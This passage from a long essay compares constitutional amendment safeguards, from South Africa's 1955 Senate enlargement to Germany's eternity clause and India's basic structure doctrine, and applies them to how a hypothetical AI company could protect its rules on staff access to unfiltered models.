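A two-thirds rule fails in every case but the first. A rule requiring four votes instead of a fraction would hold after the resignation but not after the extra subordinate joined. Only a four-fifths rule holds in every case, and even that would fail with enough new seats. If *b* members refuse to go along, a chief executive who needs a fraction *f* of the votes must have at least *b* × *f* / (1 − *f*) loyal members. Against two outsiders, that is four loyal members for a two-thirds rule and eight for a four-fifths rule. A higher fraction makes it harder, but not impossible,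 to pack the committee with people who will supply the missing votes.

### South Africa's enlarged Senate

South Africa's government packed a legislature in this way in 1955. The doubly entrenched clause in the South Africa Act of 1909 protected the voting rights of the Cape's Coloured people, the official term for people of mixed ancestry. Parliament could remove them from the common roll, the list of voters they shared with white people, only if two-thirds of all members voted to do so at a joint sitting.

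The National Party won power in 1948 on a program of apartheid, but without a two-thirds majority. In 1951 it passed a law by ordinary majorities that moved Coloured voters to a separate roll. The Appellate Division, then the country's highest court, struck down the law in *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952). Parliament then passed an Act making itself a court with power to overrule the judges, and the judges struck that down as well. The government next sought the required two-thirds majority at joint sittings in 1953 and 1954, but fell short.

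In 1955 a new prime minister, J. G. Strijdom, changed the membership of the joint sitting instead. The drafters of 1909 had entrenched the voting rights and the two-thirds rule but not the composition of the Senate, which an ordinary Act could alter. The Senate Act increased the number of senators from 48 to 89. It also gave all of a province's elected seats to the party with a majority there, whereas the parties had previously shared them in proportion. The National Party then held 77 of the 89 seats. Two-thirds of the enlarged joint sitting was 166 votes, and the party now had about 170. In 1956 the joint sitting took Coloured voters off the common roll.

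The government had also prepared for the lawsuit. A separate Act required eleven judges to sit in cases about the validity of Acts of Parliament, and the government appointed new judges to make up the number. In *Collins v Minister of the Interior* (1957), the court upheld the scheme by ten votes to one. The majority reasoned that Parliament had the power to reconstitute the Senate and that its motive was irrelevant. Oliver Schreiner, the one dissenter, argued that a Senate designed to supply the missing votes was not a house of parliament within the meaning of the two-thirds clause. In 1960, Parliament cut the Senate back to little more than its old size.

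A doubly entrenched two-thirds requirement protected Coloured voters, but a simple majority could get around it by creating new senators. The example company's fourth rule has the same gap, so it should also cover the number of seats on the committee, the power to fill them, and what happens when one is vacant. If the board controls the committee's membership, those limits have to bind the board as well, because otherwise the chief executive could ask it for another seat.

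### Hungary since 2010

The electoral system gave Hungary's governing parties the two-thirds majority they needed without their having to add any seats. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the vote. Most seats went to the winners of individual districts or were filled through a complicated system of lists, and the alliance received 263 of 386. Two-thirds was 258, so blocking required 129 members, and all the other parties and independents together had only 123.

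The constitution of the time also required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to prepare a new one, which would have forced Fidesz to bargain with its opponents. But a two-thirds majority could amend the constitution, including this requirement, and the new majority repealed it. It also changed how parliament chose judges for the Constitutional Court. Until then, Tsebelis explains, each party had one vote on nominations regardless of its size. The change took away the smaller parties' power to block nominees, and the government quickly appointed two judges. In 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, without needing any opposition votes.

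Fidesz then used the two-thirds threshold to protect itself. Over the years it passed several hundred "cardinal" laws, which only a two-thirds majority can change, as Molnár (2026) reported in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* ("Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments"). They covered farmland, the central bank and the state audit office, among other things. A future government with an ordinary majority could not change them, but Fidesz could, because it won two-thirds again in 2014, 2018 and 2022, according to a report by the Südosteuropa-Gesellschaft (2026), a German association for the study of southeastern Europe.

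In April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz, winning 70 percent of the seats in Hungary's parliament with 54 percent of the vote. Fidesz had won about 68 percent of the seats with the same share of the vote in 2022. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, calls the two results mirror images. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats (Uitz, *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*), which left the other parties with 58, fewer than the 67 needed for a blocking minority.

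The new majority has used its power quickly. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit retroactively, which in practice bars Orbán from returning to the post, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) from OSW, a Warsaw research institute. On July 13 parliament passed the seventeenth amendment to the Fundamental Law by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz and its ally boycotted the vote. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reported that the amendment lets parliament remove a president who refuses to sign a constitutional amendment. The same package limits members of parliament to 12 years and makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70. CEPA's *Operation Cleansing Fire Singes Orban Allies* recounts that President Tamás Sulyok, whom the previous parliament had chosen, was out of office within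 about 100 days of the election.

Magyar has defended all this by pointing to a "clear, huge two-thirds mandate to dismantle this system". The conservative Heritage Foundation, which quotes the remark in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, considers the argument constitutionally dangerous. Heritage sympathizes with the other side, but its worry about precedent is reasonable. Sadurski, who has no such sympathies, also leaves open whether using the other side's methods against it will turn out well. A two-thirds rule depends only on the number of votes, so it can't distinguish between capturing institutions and repairing them.

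Tisza's other plans would weaken its own position. It wants to sharply reduce the number of cardinal laws. According to HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026), it also wants a more proportional electoral system, which would make it harder for one party to win a constitutional majority. Under strict proportionality, 54 percent of the vote would have given Tisza about 107 seats, and it could not have changed Orbán's cardinal laws. Because the electoral reform would restrain future leaders like Magyar as well as those like Orbán, a cut in the number of cardinal laws should accompany it.

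A new constitution may follow. Máté (2026), writing in a newspaper close to Fidesz, argues in *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* that even Tisza's large base might not produce the turnout that a valid referendum requires. On December 3, Pester Lloyd's *Magyar kündigt gesellschaftliche Debatte über neue Verfassung an* (2026) reported that Magyar would open the framework for drafting the constitution to consultation that week.

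In a company, the method of appointing the committee's members has the same role as an electoral system. If the chief executive chooses three of the five members, a three-to-two vote (60 percent) can look like broad agreement when it reflects only the chief executive's opinion.

### Different hurdles for different rules

Hungary's cardinal laws show the risk of applying a single high threshold to hundreds of laws as well as the constitution. The alternative is to sort rules into tiers, each with its own amendment procedure. South Africa did this in section 74 of its 1996 constitution. The National Assembly has 400 members, and each of the nine provinces has one vote on constitutional amendments in the National Council of Provinces.

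| What the amendment changes | National Assembly | National Council of Provinces |
|---|---|---|
| The founding values in section 1, or the clause that sets this hurdle | 75 percent (300 votes) | Six provinces |
| The Bill of Rights | Two-thirds (267 votes) | Six provinces |
| Provisions that affect the provinces or their Council | Two-thirds (267 votes) | Six provinces |
| Everything else | Two-thirds (267 votes) | No vote required |

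The tiers have mattered in practice. After the 2004 election the African National Congress had 279 seats, enough to change the Bill of Rights if six provinces agreed but not enough to change the founding values. By December 2021 the party held well under two-thirds of the seats, and a bill to amend the Bill of Rights so that the state could take land without compensation failed with 204 votes in favour.

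The top tier's threshold also applies to changes to that threshold, as double entrenchment requires. But the rules on how voters elect the National Assembly are in the lowest tier. In principle, a party with two-thirds of the seats could rewrite them to its own advantage and win 75 percent at the next election, although the courts might well object. Canada's drafters were more careful on this point. Changing the composition of the Supreme Court or the amendment procedure requires the consent of every province, while most other amendments require the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, which together must have at least half the population.

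Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, argue that most constitutional provisions should be easy to amend and a few very hard. If every provision is hard to amend, politicians cannot fix even technical mistakes, and they may pressure judges into reinterpreting the constitution or replace it entirely. A temporary majority can entrench itself if every provision is easy to amend. Moderate difficulty for every provision would make corrections needlessly hard and still leave the most important rules too easy to change.

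Dixon and Landau make modest claims about what tiers achieve. They think of tiers as a speed bump that slows antidemocratic change and gives courts and the public time to respond. Drafters may still protect too much or too little, leave wording that an aspiring autocrat can get around, or set the higher hurdle too low to stop anyone.

The main task is therefore deciding what belongs in the top tier. *Justification by constitution and tiered constitutional design?* (2024) reserves the strongest protection for a "democratic minimum core", where reasonable people have less to disagree about. The nearest equivalent in an access policy is probably the rules that let people notice and reverse a bad decision. If the example company admits the wrong security firm to a program, it can remove the firm the next week, but if it stops keeping logs, it may never learn what went wrong. By this reasoning,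 logging, the second-person rule, the amendment rule and the committee's composition belong in the top tier, and the list of partners does not.

### Who decides which tier applies

Suppose the committee adopts those two tiers, with four votes for the upper and three for the lower. The chief executive then proposes changing the policy's glossary to define "unfiltered model" as a model with no filters at all, so a model with one trivial filter would no longer count. The second-person rule would keep its wording, but the chief executive could use almost any internal model alone. The chief executive calls this a clarification that needs three votes, and the outsiders say it needs four.

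Constitutions sort changes into tiers in two ways. Some, like South Africa's, list the protected provisions, so anyone who can read the bill can usually tell which procedure applies. But a list can miss changes elsewhere that have the same effect, such as the glossary amendment. Others sort changes by their effect. Ecuador's requires a harder procedure for changes that "alter the fundamental structure" of the state, and a constituent assembly, a body elected to write a constitution, for changes that restrict rights or alter the amendment procedure. This approach is much harder to evade, but someone has to judge what effect a change will have. In Ecuador, the Constitutional Court decides this, as Dixon and Landau note.

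If nobody independent decides which procedure a change must follow, the people proposing it will choose the easiest one. In 2022, Arkansas's legislature asked voters to make it harder for citizens to pass ballot measures, and the voters refused. In 2023, the legislature used an ordinary law to raise a different hurdle, requiring organizers to collect a minimum number of signatures in 50 counties instead of 15. Voters had rejected a similar idea in 2020, according to Tsebelis.

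Labels don't help much either. Albert (2020), in *Constitutional Amendment in Constitutional Democracies*, describes changes that governments passed as amendments although they remade the constitution, such as Turkey's move from a parliamentary to a presidential system. Albert calls a change an amendment only if it fits the existing framework, and otherwise calls it a dismemberment. Under this test, the glossary change would be a dismemberment because it defeats the purpose of the second-person rule. But the test measures how far a change departs from the old rules, not whether the change is good. Albert classifies an 1861 proposal to protect slavery forever in the US Constitution as an amendment, and the abolition of slavery as a dismemberment. If an access policy began with bad rules, the test would protect them in the same way.

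The example company has several options for who decides which tier a proposal belongs in. If a majority of the committee decides, the three insiders can vote to put the glossary change in the lower tier and then pass it, avoiding the four-vote requirement. If the chair decides, the protection depends on who the chair is. An outside reviewer would be a better choice, provided that the chief executive can't replace the reviewer. A simpler arrangement is to let any one member move a proposal to the upper tier. The drawback is that an overcautious member could send routine matters there too, and with independent members the chance that a good proposal fails would rise from 5.8 to 26 percent. The company could reduce this risk by letting the reviewer send a proposal back down when the objection is plainly unfounded.

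Whoever decides should consider each part of a proposal separately. Hungary's seventeenth amendment put the removal of a president, term limits for legislators and a retirement age for judges into one vote. If the chief executive combined the glossary change with ten useful corrections, members might accept the change to get the corrections. The committee could either vote on each item separately or require the whole package to meet the strictest requirement that applies to any item in it.

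## Separate bodies, delays and changes that exclude their authors

Voting thresholds and tiers leave the decision with one body, so anyone who picks or persuades its members can pass any change. Constitutions therefore often send a change to other people as well, delay it, or stop its authors from benefiting from it. A company can combine any of these with the four-vote rule.

### Ratification by a second body

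Article V of the US Constitution separates proposing an amendment from ratifying it. Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the state legislatures can require Congress to call a convention to propose one. The states then ratify the amendment through their legislatures or special conventions. State legislators answer to different sets of voters and have their own powers to defend, so a faction that controls Congress still has to win in 38 states.

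A second body adds protection only if it might disagree with the first. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the Constitution protects flag burning, members of Congress tried repeatedly to overturn the ruling by amendment. Their closest attempt passed the House and failed in the Senate by one vote. According to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, every state had already signaled that it would ratify, so requiring the states' approval would have added no protection.

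A second body can also stop blocking amendments without any change to the amendment rule. In the Czech Republic, amendments need three-fifths majorities in both houses of parliament. An amendment on the right to use firearms passed the lower house easily but fell seven votes short in the Senate, where the Social Democrats held 25 of the 81 seats. By 2021, two rounds of elections had left them with three seats, and a second attempt to put gun rights in the constitution succeeded. Czech voters changed the Senate's membership, which is how the system should work, but in a company the chief executive might choose the second body's new members.

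The natural second body for the example company is the group of trustees to which the outside trustee belongs. Suppose it has three members, two of whom must ratify any change to a protected rule. When four committee votes are required and the three insiders vote together, an abusive change passes the committee 7.2 percent of the time. If each trustee independently backs such a change with probability 0.2, two or more do so 10.4 percent of the time, and the change passes both stages 0.75 percent of the time. If the trustees always follow the chief executive, it still passes both 7.2 percent of the time.

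Partial overlap matters too, because the figure roughly doubles to 1.6 percent if the trustee on the committee also votes on ratification and votes the same way both times. That trustee should probably let a substitute cast the second vote. The trustees also need their own access to the outside reviewer, because if they hear only the chief executive's account of a proposal, they are likely to make the same mistakes as the committee.

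Requiring ratification also makes more good changes fail. If each trustee wrongly blocks a good change with probability 0.2, the share that fail rises from 23 to 31 percent. A second requirement can also defeat a change that most voters support, as it has in Australia, where constitutional amendments need a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states. In 1977, 62 percent of voters supported a change to senators' terms, but it failed because it won in only three states.

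The trustees would need a deadline and a rule on what happens if they miss it. Congress sent the states an amendment on congressional pay in 1789 with no deadline, and they finished ratifying it in 1992. Guyana allows six months. Its legislature unanimously supported an amendment to forbid discrimination based on sexual orientation, but the president refused to approve it after a campaign by Christian groups, and the time ran out. If a proposal would loosen access, it seems right to treat the trustees' silence as refusal, because that gives the chief executive a reason to answer their questions promptly.

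### Two votes with an election between them

The Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, must pass a constitutional amendment twice in identical wording, with a parliamentary election between the two votes. The purpose is to protect democracy by allowing time for reflection, according to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*. Under the rule in force until April 2027, a simple majority is enough both times. One-third of the members can also force a referendum on the pending amendment, held on election day (Ruotsi 2025, *Political Consensus in the Balance*).

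Because the wording must be identical, the new parliament can accept or reject an amendment but cannot rewrite it, so nobody can add a clause that voters had no chance to see. But the new parliament also cannot correct a drafting mistake or separate a good provision from a bad one in the same package.

In November 2026 the Riksdag gave final approval to a stricter rule. From April 2027, the first vote will need at least half of all members and the second will need two-thirds. The Sweden Democrats, who voted against it, had argued that the higher threshold could delay urgent reforms. The party-by-party count in the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026) shows at least 243 of the 349 members in favor, more than the 233 needed for two-thirds. The majority therefore met the requirement it was setting for its successors, which the government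 of New South Wales had not done in 1929.

The interval between the votes can be short. The Riksdag first approved a package on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association on May 20, 2026, and adopted it on November 11, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). Voters also weigh many issues in an election, so a governing coalition's victory does not necessarily show that they support its constitutional changes.

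Still, an election can change the outcome. In Belgium, parliament first declares which provisions it wants to revise, an election follows, and the new parliament needs a two-thirds majority to revise them. A coalition of Catholics and Socialists started this process in 1965 to reform relations between Dutch and French speakers. It then lost its two-thirds majority in the election, and the second vote never took place. A later government, which also lacked two-thirds, spent more than two years negotiating with other parties before it passed a reform in 1970.

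Politicians have found several ways around the election. Luxembourg's parliament used to declare before every scheduled election that it intended to revise the constitution, sometimes listing many articles at once, so nearly every new parliament could amend it. In 2003 Luxembourg replaced the election with a gap of at least three months between two votes, and let 25,000 voters demand a referendum in place of the second vote. After Belgium's 2010 election, parliament added a temporary clause to the amendment article so that sitting members could revise 15 listed items without another election.

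El Salvador's governing party formally observed the delay required for constitutional amendments but defeated its purpose. One assembly had to approve an amendment and the next had to ratify it by two-thirds. International IDEA's *Congress approves change to procedure for constitutional amendments* (2024) records that the outgoing assembly approved a change to this procedure on April 29, 2024, after the February 4 election and three days before the new assembly took office. Voters had therefore chosen the ratifying assembly before they could know what it would ratify. ConstitutionNet's *El Salvador's president rewrites constitution to allow changes at will* notes that the Supreme Court had ruled in 2017 that the first approval must come at least six months before the end of a term.

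The new assembly ratified the change with 57 votes. Since then, any 45 of its 60 members have been able to amend the constitution without waiting for an election, according to Dinero's *Amendments to the constitution approved in a single legislative period*. In 2025 the governing party used this power to permit indefinite presidential re-election, completing a process that ConstitutionNet's *From Term Limits to No Limits* traces back to 2021.

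### What could replace an election in a company

Companies have no general elections. Shareholders usually elect directors every year, but they vote as investors, and a founder with enough shares can decide the result alone. Employees know the models better, but the chief executive can dismiss them, and many own shares whose value depends on the next release. Neither group's vote would be a very good test of whether to loosen an access rule.

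Scheduling a second vote after some members have been replaced looks more promising. Suppose a change to a protected rule needs four of five votes, and then four of five again after new people have taken both outside seats. If the three insiders vote as a bloc and don't change their minds, an abusive change passes both votes 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for a single vote. If the chief executive and the two subordinates were also replaced, it would pass 0.5 percent of the time. If the same five people vote the same way both times, the second vote makes no difference. Costa Rica's legislature considers a proposed amendment three times at six-day intervals, but Tsebelis doubts that this makes passage much harder, because the same parliament is voting.

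The trustees should fill the outside seats on dates fixed in advance. Otherwise the chief executive could delay the second vote until sympathetic members had joined. The company could also publish the proposed wording and the reviewer's opinion of it before the second vote, leaving out security details. Critics, customers and government evaluators could then object, although nobody would have to act on their objections.

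Waiting for two seats to change hands could take a year, which is a long time in AI development, so the company should reserve this procedure for a handful of rules. Some shorter delays already exist, such as the 14 days Anthropic waits before using a new model for research and the time locks in some blockchain software. These shorter waits give people time to notice a mistake but leave the same people in charge.

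### Exceptions for urgent changes

Any long delay needs an exception for emergencies. Section 73 of Finland's constitution provides one (translated in Constitute Project, *Finland 1999 (rev. 2018)*). Normally, parliament votes by majority to hold a proposed amendment over until after the next election, and the new parliament can then adopt it with two-thirds of the votes cast. But if five-sixths of the votes cast declare the proposal urgent, the sitting parliament can adopt it at once by a two-thirds vote. The same procedure covers temporary laws that depart from the constitution without changing its text.

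In July 2024 Finland's parliament used the urgent route for a law that lets the government restrict asylum applications at the border with Russia, which Finland accused of sending migrants to pressure it. The vote on urgency was 167 to 31, according to the Finnish Parliament's *Parliament passes legislation to combat instrumentalised entry*. Section 73 requires five-sixths of the votes cast, so 165 would have been enough, and the motion would have failed if three supporters had switched sides. The Associated Press' *Finnish lawmakers approve controversial law to turn away migrants at border* (2024) gave the minimum as 167, which is five-sixths of all 200 seats.

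The law was supposed to last one year. In June 2025 parliament voted 168 to 29 to extend it to the end of 2026 (Finnish Parliament, *Parliament approved Border Security Act by 168–29 vote*, 2025). On November 18, 2026, it voted 170 to 19 to extend the law to the end of 2028, again by the urgent route (Demokraatti, *Rajalaki sai jatkoa*, 2026). The parliament elected in 2023 has extended its own exception twice, the second time well past the election due in April 2027.

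*Parliament Extends Finland's Asylum Turnback Law* (Teige, 2026) reports that the government has never used the power. Its defenders can reply that the threat persists. According to Xinhua's *Finland to extend border security law, keep land crossings with Russia closed* (2026), the interior ministry says that closing the border crossings has been enough so far but that the situation could deteriorate quickly. The very large majorities also suggest a real consensus. But a five-sixths requirement mainly tests how many people agree that a matter is urgent, and when a power has gone unused for two and a half years, it is hard to tell whether its supporters consider it urgent or are being cautious.

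In the example company, five-sixths of five seats rounds up to all five, so either outsider could stop a proposal from being treated as urgent. That seems right, because the urgent procedure skips the main safeguard. An urgent change should expire after, say, 30 days, and any extension should require the slow procedure. There should be no urgent route for changing the amendment rule itself.

The company could let restrictions on access take effect immediately and make only relaxations wait. If a partner's account is stolen, someone has to be able to close it within minutes, and a mistaken closure is easy to undo. Restrictions on the reviewer's access to the logs would also need to wait, because otherwise a chief executive could lock the reviewer out immediately.

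### Rules that keep the benefit from their authors

The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which took two centuries to ratify, prevents any law changing the pay of members of Congress from taking effect "until an election of Representatives shall have intervened". Members can still vote for a raise, but voters elect a new House before it takes effect.

The amendment only delays the benefit. Most House members who run again win, so most who vote for a raise can expect to collect it. A law can also adjust pay automatically each year. In *Boehner v. Anderson* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld such a law because an election had taken place before the first adjustment. Later adjustments did not each need a new vote or a new election.

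South Korea's constitution goes further, because under Article 128(2) an amendment that lengthens the president's term or permits re-election does not apply to the president in office when it is proposed. The country had good reason for such a rule. In 1954, supporters of President Syngman Rhee proposed an amendment exempting him from the two-term limit, and it won 135 of 203 votes, just short of the required two-thirds (135.33). The presiding officer declared the amendment defeated, but two days later Rhee's party rounded the threshold down to 135 and declared it passed.

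In 2018, President Moon Jae-in proposed replacing the single five-year term with two four-year terms. Article 128(2) barred him from benefiting from the change, but the opposition had other reasons to refuse it. The amendment failed because only 114 of 288 legislators voted.

The case for these rules resembles Buchanan and Tullock's point about choosing a voting rule before anyone knows who will win under it. The philosopher John Rawls popularized a similar idea, the "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it. In a 2001 article, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule called constitutional provisions that work this way "veil of ignorance rules". For example, a president who cannot have a third term is more likely to judge third terms by what would be good for the country.

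The resemblance to Rawls's veil is imperfect. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be anyone, including the person a rule harms most, and so has reason to be fair to everyone. A president under Article 128(2), by contrast, knows who is excluded and may have a good idea of who comes next. A party can still benefit through its next candidate, and an outgoing leader through a loyal successor. People who will soon leave may also impose burdens on their successors that they would not accept themselves.

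Greece requires two parliaments, with an election in between, to approve an amendment. One must approve it by a simple majority and the other by three-fifths, in either order. Tsebelis observes that a government that expects to stay in power will want the simple-majority vote after the election, while parties that expect to lose will prefer to leave the three-fifths vote to their opponents. The election affects which order each side prefers, but both still act in their own interests.

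Rules can also exempt people already in office from a change. Under Sweden's new rules on judges, a change to the retirement age will not apply to judges already serving, so a government can't lower the age to remove particular judges. The example company could protect its two outsiders in the same way, by applying any new rule on terms or qualifications only to their successors.

### A worked case: unlogged access

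Suppose that on March 1 the chief executive proposes a new class of access, called confidential research, for which the company would keep no logs. It would take effect on April 1. The stated reason is that records of biological tests could be dangerous if stolen. Under an existing rule in the policy, anyone in post when a new kind of access is proposed may not use it for a year after it takes effect.

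The rule removes the most obvious bad motive. A chief executive who wants an unlogged session next weekend would have to wait 13 months, by which time the company will probably have replaced the model. If the chief executive withdraws the proposal on learning this, the committee learns something useful. But a more patient chief executive loses much less. One with a 90 percent chance of still holding the post when the bar ends keeps 90 percent of the expected benefit, if a later session would be just as valuable.

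The chief executive could also get around the rule through a friend, whom the company could hire on March 2 to run the sessions and pass on the results. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover people who join after the proposal and work under anyone it bars. In most companies that includes every new employee, so in practice nobody could use the new class for a year. Restrictions on who may propose a change, which have come before Kenya's courts, are also easy to evade through a willing colleague. The chief executive could ask the head of research to make the proposal, which would defeat a rule that bars only the proposer but not one that bars everyone in post.

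Enforcement is harder still, because without logs nobody could tell whether a barred person had used the model. The access software would have to record at least who opened each session and when, even if it kept none of the content.

The rule would also obstruct an honest version of the proposal. The people who understand the biological tests already work at the company, and the rule would shut them out for a year. They would have a strong reason to look for another solution, such as an encrypted log that the outside reviewer and a second person can open only together. The log would deal with the risk of theft, and the committee could adopt it without giving anyone unlogged access.

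The committee should therefore reject the original proposal even if nobody in post could ever benefit from it, because unlogged access would be just as dangerous in a successor's hands. A bar on benefiting suits permissions that are reasonable in themselves but tempting to the people who grant them, such as a larger computing budget for executives' own projects. For these, the company could permanently exclude the proposer, as South Korea does. It should also put the bar under the four-vote rule to prevent a two-step change, which Article 128(2) does not explicitly prevent.

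### No amendments during an emergency

Some constitutions forbid amendments when people are frightened or cannot deliberate freely. In July 1940, weeks after Germany defeated France, the French parliament voted 569 to 80 to give Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers to write a new constitution. The constitution France adopted in 1946 banned amendments while foreign forces occupied any of the country's European territory. Bans in Belgium, Spain and Brazil differ in when they apply and how much they stop.

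| Provision | When it applies | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Article 196 | War, or when parliament cannot meet freely on Belgian territory | Starting or continuing a revision |
| Spain, Article 169 | War, or a state of alarm, emergency or siege | Starting an amendment |
| Brazil, Article 60 | Federal intervention in a state, or a state of defense or siege | Amending the constitution |

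Spain's wording seems to allow an amendment already under way to continue, while Belgium's does not. The bigger weakness is that many of these bans apply only after a formal declaration, which the government usually controls. Poland's constitution also forbids amendments during a formal state of emergency, but in 2020 the government responded to Covid under ordinary health laws and never declared one. Members of the governing party were therefore able to propose an amendment extending President Andrzej Duda's term by two years because of the pandemic. It failed only because it lacked a two-thirds majority.

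A government can also block amendments that others want by declaring an emergency. In February 2018, Brazil's president, Michel Temer, put the federal government in charge of security in Rio de Janeiro. The ban then stopped Congress from passing any amendment, including Temer's own pension reform. He already lacked the votes for that reform, and some observers thought the intervention gave the government a convenient way to drop it.

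An AI company's emergencies might include a theft of model weights, a rival's sudden release or an urgent government demand. Each would give someone a plausible reason to loosen a rule quickly. The example company could forbid relaxing its protected rules during a security incident and for two weeks afterwards. The reviewer or any single committee member should be able to declare an incident, to avoid Poland's problem. The declaration should lapse after two weeks unless four members renew it, which would avoid the problem Brazil had.

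The ban would leave the committee free to restrict access, but the company might still need other temporary powers. Sweden has just added a sensible arrangement for such powers to its constitution. In a serious peacetime crisis, a qualified majority of the Riksdag will be able to give the government special powers to issue regulations, and the Riksdag can revoke them at any time, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap (vilande grundlagsförslag m.m.)* (2026). The example company could likewise require four votes to grant emergency powers and let any two members end them, so that the two outsiders could end them without help from anyone who reports to the chief executive.

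## Unamendable clauses and courts that strike down amendments

Every hurdle described so far can be overcome if enough of the right people agree for long enough. Some constitutions therefore forbid certain changes altogether, and some courts strike down amendments that passed by the correct procedure. Similarly, four committee members and two trustees at the example company could vote to stop logging the use of unfiltered models, and the company must decide whether to allow that.

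### Germany's Article 79(3)

Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, normally allows any amendment that wins two-thirds of both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. But Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. Lawyers call a provision like Article 79(3) an unamendable clause or an eternity clause.

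The drafters had the Weimar Republic in mind. In March 1933 its parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies. The Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. Preuss (2019), in *The Eternity Clause*, mentions speculation that an unamendable clause would have forced Hitler to break the law openly and might have kept him from power. A clause would hardly have stopped people who were arresting legislators, but the Act made the takeover look legal to judges and civil servants, some of whom might otherwise have refused to cooperate.

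Article 79(3) protects principles and leaves their details open. A 1968 amendment allowed the state to intercept letters and phone calls without telling the people concerned, and replaced their right to go to court with review by a body that parliament appoints. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority held that parliament may not abandon a protected principle but may modify it for good reasons. The court has since reviewed other amendments under Article 79(3) and has not struck any down.

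Drafters can also make too much permanent. In a 2017 case about banning a neo-Nazi party, the German court observed that constitutional monarchies and centralized states can be free democracies too. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024) explains that the court therefore would not ban a party merely for opposing republicanism or federalism, even though Article 79(3) forbids parliament to abolish either.

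The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 742 national constitutions adopted since 1789 and found unamendable clauses in 212 of them, a little over 28 percent. The share was 17 percent among constitutions adopted before 1945 and 54 percent among those adopted from 1989 on.

Most of these clauses forbid changes to certain subjects but not to themselves, the same flaw that undid Queensland's two-thirds rule in 1908. Roznai (2014) concludes that in practice politicians can amend these clauses. Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, listed collective ownership of the main means of production among its unamendable principles. In 1989 parliament removed it from the list. Few people regret this, but a parliament could remove a better principle the same way.

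Preuss notes the possible reply that an unamendable clause must protect itself because it would otherwise have no purpose. A drafter doesn't need to rely on this argument. The example company could write: "No amendment may end the logging of any use of an unfiltered model, end the outside reviewer's power to inspect the logs, or change this sentence."

### The dead hand and the power to start again

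The usual objection to unamendable clauses is that they let the "dead hand" of past drafters control people who never agreed to them. In *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, Roznai discusses the related worries that people who cannot change a principle lawfully may turn to revolution, and that judges who enforce the clause get the last word on a society's values.

Roznai replies by distinguishing two powers. The power to make a constitution, which theorists call constituent power, belongs to the people. They delegate the power to amend it to a parliament or another body, on terms they choose. An unamendable clause limits only the delegated power, so the people can still make a new constitution. Article 146 of the Basic Law expressly allows for this, providing that the Basic Law lapses once a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect.

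This largely answers the objection that unamendable clauses let past generations rule the living, but someone still has to act for the people. In 2011, Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to adopt an entirely new Hungarian constitution. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on unamendable clauses in Europe, quote the constitutional scholar Gábor Halmai's conclusion that no such clause would have prevented this. An unamendable clause therefore works only if replacing the constitution is harder than amending it and involves different people, so in practice "unamendable" means that someone other than the usual amending body must make the change.

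That is a reasonable aim for a company. The board created the access committee and has authority over it, and if the board and the trustees could jointly adopt a new policy, no committee member would be bound by an old rule that nobody could change. They may well need a new policy, because in five years the company might have a better way to supervise its models than logging, and a clause written today could require it to keep logging as well. The company should therefore protect as little as possible from amendment, and describe what the rule achieves instead of the technology. A rule that "an outsider can find out who used an unfiltered model, when and for what" will probably stay useful longer than a requirement to store particular files.

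### The power to amend and the power to destroy

When a constitution has an unamendable clause, judges know that the drafters wanted a limit. Courts in several countries have also found limits that are not written in the constitution. They do so under the unconstitutional amendment doctrine, which allows a court to strike down an amendment because of what it does, even if it was passed by the correct procedure. The doctrine sounds contradictory because an amendment becomes part of the constitution and seems to rank equally with the rest of it.

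The doctrine's defenders answer that the power to amend is delegated. A builder hired to renovate a house may move many walls, but may not demolish the house and put up a shop. The contract need not say so, because the limit follows from what "renovate" means. Likewise, they argue, a parliament gets its power to amend from the constitution and cannot use it to destroy the constitution.

The German scholar Dietrich Conrad made this argument in a 1965 lecture in Banaras, and India's Supreme Court made it famous in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*. The petitioner, who headed a Hindu monastery, was challenging Kerala's land reforms, but the case became a dispute over how far Parliament could amend the constitution. In 1967 the court had ruled by six votes to five that no amendment could take away fundamental rights. Parliament responded in 1971 with an amendment declaring that it could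 change any provision. On April 24, 1973, thirteen judges ruled by seven votes to six that Parliament could amend any provision, including the fundamental rights, but could not alter the constitution's "basic structure".

Justice H. R. Khanna, who cast the deciding vote, reasoned that the word "amendment" implies that the old constitution survives with its identity intact. Parliament could therefore rewrite much of it, but could not use the amendment procedure to turn India into a dictatorship or a hereditary monarchy.

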